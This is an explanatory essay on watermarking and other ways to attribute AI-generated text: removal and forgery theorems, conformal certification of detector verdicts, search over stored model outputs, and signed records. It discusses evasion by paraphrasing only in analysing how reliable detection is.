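The definitions also separated quality from detectability, which many people find hard to believe. A distortion-free watermark keeps the model's word probabilities unchanged on average over keys. As Mowshowitz notes, models already take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, and the watermark only substitutes a different one. The technology blogger John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), reasons that models draw words at random because this makes the prose better, so choosing them for another purpose must make it at least slightly worse. But the prose benefits because the model draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and the watermark preserves those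 proportions on average.

Goedecke seems to have come to accept this view. In July 2026 he said Google's claim that its watermark did no harm was suspicious. After Anthropic's announcement, he told others that watermarks only replace existing randomness, and that the fear of getting a worse word is a misunderstanding.

Theory also showed early that no one could promise a watermark that is impossible to remove, at least against an attacker who can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues published their theorem about removal in 2023, well before the EU's marking obligation began to apply. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) had already observed in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that text watermarks were not generally robust, and he doubted that detectors would win the arms race. The theorem added a reason to think that better engineering would not fix this against such an attacker. Piet, Sitawarin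 and colleagues (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested watermarks for quality, the amount of text they need and resistance to tampering, and judged them good enough to deploy. Both assessments can be right, because a watermark that a determined attacker can remove may still be useful for other purposes.

Formal definitions helped most with forgery. They made clear that a low false-positive rate does not protect against it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* made unforgeability one of the properties to prove, and later researchers could then ask how much a forger has to see and how close a forgery may come to genuine text.

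### Where the framing fell short

The robustness theorems measure edits by the number of changed symbols, but a teacher cares about who did the work. If a student rewrites a chatbot's essay entirely in their own words, Mowshowitz considers the loss of the watermark a success. If a second model does the rewriting, the watermark has failed, even though the number of changed tokens may be the same.

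Most of the theorems also assume an unrealistic attacker. Some assume an editor who changes words at random without reading the text. Others allow an editor who knows the key but can make only a few changes. The removal theorem assumes someone who can judge the quality of any response. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* defends this assumption by suggesting that an attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to judge. That is plausible for a determined attacker, but the typical cheat has only a free paraphraser and ten minutes. None of the definitions measures how much time, money or text quality an attacker gives up to remove a watermark, which is mostly what Goedecke and Aaronson disagree about.

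Stating each property separately can also hide the trade-offs between them. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its researchers found that the properties people want from a watermark often conflict, and that every design approach had vulnerabilities. A provider can quote a theorem about one property without saying what it gave up to get it.

The largest mismatch is that the formal definitions cover whether a key influenced a text, while the purpose is to know who wrote it. Sometimes, though, the key's influence is what someone wants to check. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Mahesh Balan describes a plan at Claremont Graduate University to have students use only the university's copy of an open coding model, and to check for its watermark in the work they hand in. The university holds the key, and students have a reason to keep the watermark instead of removing it. However, short programs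 may carry too weak a signal to check.

The EU's requirement is much broader, since people must be able to detect AI output in general. Another commenter, Alex Selby, argues that this is impossible to satisfy because every model capable of paraphrasing would need a watermark, including those people modify and run at home.

Much of the disappointment comes from assuming that the definitions guarantee more than they do. Researchers sometimes encouraged this assumption, for example by mentioning paraphrasing in the abstract of the Unigram paper.

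But the definitions have one real gap, which is text that a person and a model wrote together. Soundness applies when the key had no influence on the text, and completeness applies when the model wrote everything and nobody edited it. Much AI-assisted writing now falls in between. Robustness covers a few of these cases, but no theorem gives the rate at which the detector should flag a human draft that a model has polished. Nemecek and colleagues note that published error rates for such text are sparse. Anyone writing a definition would first have to decide how much help from a model warrants a flag, and schools, publishers and courts will decide that differently.

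### Certifying stated conditions

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the problem is the lack of outside verification, not watermarking itself. For example, if a provider's detector wrongly attributes a person's text to the provider's model, that person can challenge the result only with the provider's own tools.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a form that a checkable claim could take. Their procedure gives one of three verdicts, using a statistical method called conformal prediction:

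1. The provider collects texts that certainly carry the watermark and texts that certainly don't. They should match the disputed text in language, subject, length and amount of editing.
2. The detector scores all of them, and then the disputed text.
3. If very few unmarked texts score as high as the disputed one, the procedure rules out "unmarked". If very few marked texts score as low, it rules out "marked".
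4. If only "marked" remains, the verdict is "watermark supported". If only "unmarked" remains, it is "not supported". If both remain or neither does, it is "inconclusive".

Suppose a provider has 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts, and accepts a 1% risk of falsely attributing the watermark and a 10% risk of falsely excluding it. Suppose also that 3 unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed text, and 120 marked texts score no higher than it. The p-value for "unmarked" is (3 + 1) / 501, or 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit, so "unmarked" is ruled out. The p-value for "marked" is 24%, which is above the 10% limit, so "marked" is not ruled out and the verdict is "supported". If 20 unmarked texts scored that high instead of 3, the p-value for "unmarked" would be 4.2%, and the verdict would be "inconclusive" because neither possibility could be ruled out.

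The two error rates hold on average if the disputed text is statistically interchangeable with the reference texts of its kind. A 1% limit requires at least 99 reference texts, because with fewer, the p-value can't fall to 1%.

Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple tournament watermark and replaced a tenth of the tokens in the marked texts. At 3,200 tokens, the verdict was "supported" for 90% of the texts. At 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's marking duty begins, it was "supported" for only 24% and inconclusive for about two-thirds. Entropy, or how much choice of words the model had, mattered as much as length. Among 1,600-token texts with 15% of tokens replaced, the verdict was inconclusive for 5% when entropy was higher and 52% when it was lower.

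The weak point is that the provider must know how heavily someone has edited the disputed text. When Delbianco and colleagues compared unedited reference texts with texts in which 15% of the tokens had been replaced, the procedure wrongly excluded the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, instead of 10%. In a real dispute, the amount of editing may be unknown. A positive verdict is safer, because editing a text that never had a watermark does not give it one.

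The procedure also loses an advantage of the original theorem, whose bound on false positives needs no samples of human writing. Like a style classifier, it needs samples of human writing that resemble the disputed text. But it accounts for repeated phrases and other features of real text that the simple formula leaves out.

Delbianco and colleagues propose that each provider publish a certificate before release. It would list the model and detector versions, languages, text lengths, levels of entropy and kinds of editing that the provider tested, including those where the detector failed. Each detector result would carry a signature and state whether the text falls within the tested conditions, and it could never present the score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Outsiders could trust the certificate only if someone independent checked it, which requires the access that Nemecek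 and colleagues ask for. Providers may also have little incentive to improve a text detector, because the Code lets them restrict it for as long as it is unreliable.

### Storing outputs and searching them

A provider that keeps every response can search for near matches instead of a statistical pattern. Krishna and colleagues tested this on text paraphrased by DIPPER. With 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2, a search based on shared words found 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased ones at a 1% false-positive rate, while a green-list watermark was still detectable in 55.8%.

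Larger stores make the search harder, because unrelated human text is more likely to resemble something in them. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million responses, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of books, and from 90% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. At one response per visit, a month's responses would be 133 times as many as their largest store held. If each response had an independent chance of matching, the threshold that gave 1% false positives with 15 million responses would give about 74% with 2 billion. To keep false positives at 1%, the provider would have to require closer matches and would miss more paraphrases. If detection kept falling by the same amount with each doubling of the store, it would be about 63% for the Wikipedia-style text.

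Storage costs little, since Krishna and colleagues estimate a month of ChatGPT's output at about 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. But the method has no theorem that links the threshold to an error rate, so the provider has to estimate the rate from samples. It also needs passages of at least about 50 tokens to work well.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing also cut the detection accuracy of retrieval by 75%, but adds that the final texts may no longer have meant the same thing. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, searching for shared words worked better than using an encoder to compare meanings, so DIPPER must have left many of the original words in place, though a current model might leave fewer.

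Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company sued over a harmful text could defend itself by showing that its stored records contain nothing like it. The accuser would have to trust that the company had not deleted the record. Records can also lead to false accusations. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat a human-written essay unchanged, the essay enters the records, and a later search will attribute it to the model. A watermark largely avoids this mistake, because a model has almost no choice of words when it copies text.

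The search weakens privacy, because even a yes-or-no answer lets people test guesses about what other customers received. Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting the search to trusted users such as teachers, and capping the number of queries. They also argue that the need to detect AI text could override a person's right under EU privacy law to have their data deleted, partly because the records might serve in legal claims. That argument is weak for billions of ordinary conversations, few of which will ever end up in court.

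A commenter on Aaronson's blog, Tim McCormack, proposes storing only digests, short codes that a program can compute from a passage but not easily reverse. Changing one word gives a passage a completely different digest. Suppose a 400-word answer consists of twenty 20-word passages. If someone replaces a tenth of the words at random, at least one passage stays intact about 93% of the time. If they replace a quarter, the chance is about 6%. Another commenter, Danylo Yakymenko, objects that the provider could add digests of text its model never wrote.

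### Signed records

A digital signature can accompany the text instead of being embedded in it. Under the C2PA standard, also known as Content Credentials, a file carries a statement of its origin and a signature that covers both the statement and the content. OpenAI was looking at metadata as an alternative shortly after it shelved its text watermark in 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

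A signature needs no entropy, so it works for a line of code or a one-word answer, and nobody can forge it without the signing key. But anyone who copies the text into an email leaves the signature behind.

Signatures make more sense when the author supplies them, because an honest writer wants to keep their signature, while a cheat wants to remove an "AI" label. A signature proves that the holder of a particular key vouches for exactly these words. It doesn't prove that they wrote them, since a student can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as their own.

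A signed history of drafts is better evidence. It could show an essay growing over several days, with deletions and false starts, and it gives a teacher something specific to ask about. A patient cheat could still retype a chatbot's answer in stages or have software imitate the process. Honest writers would have to start recording before anyone accused them and let someone else look through hours of their work.
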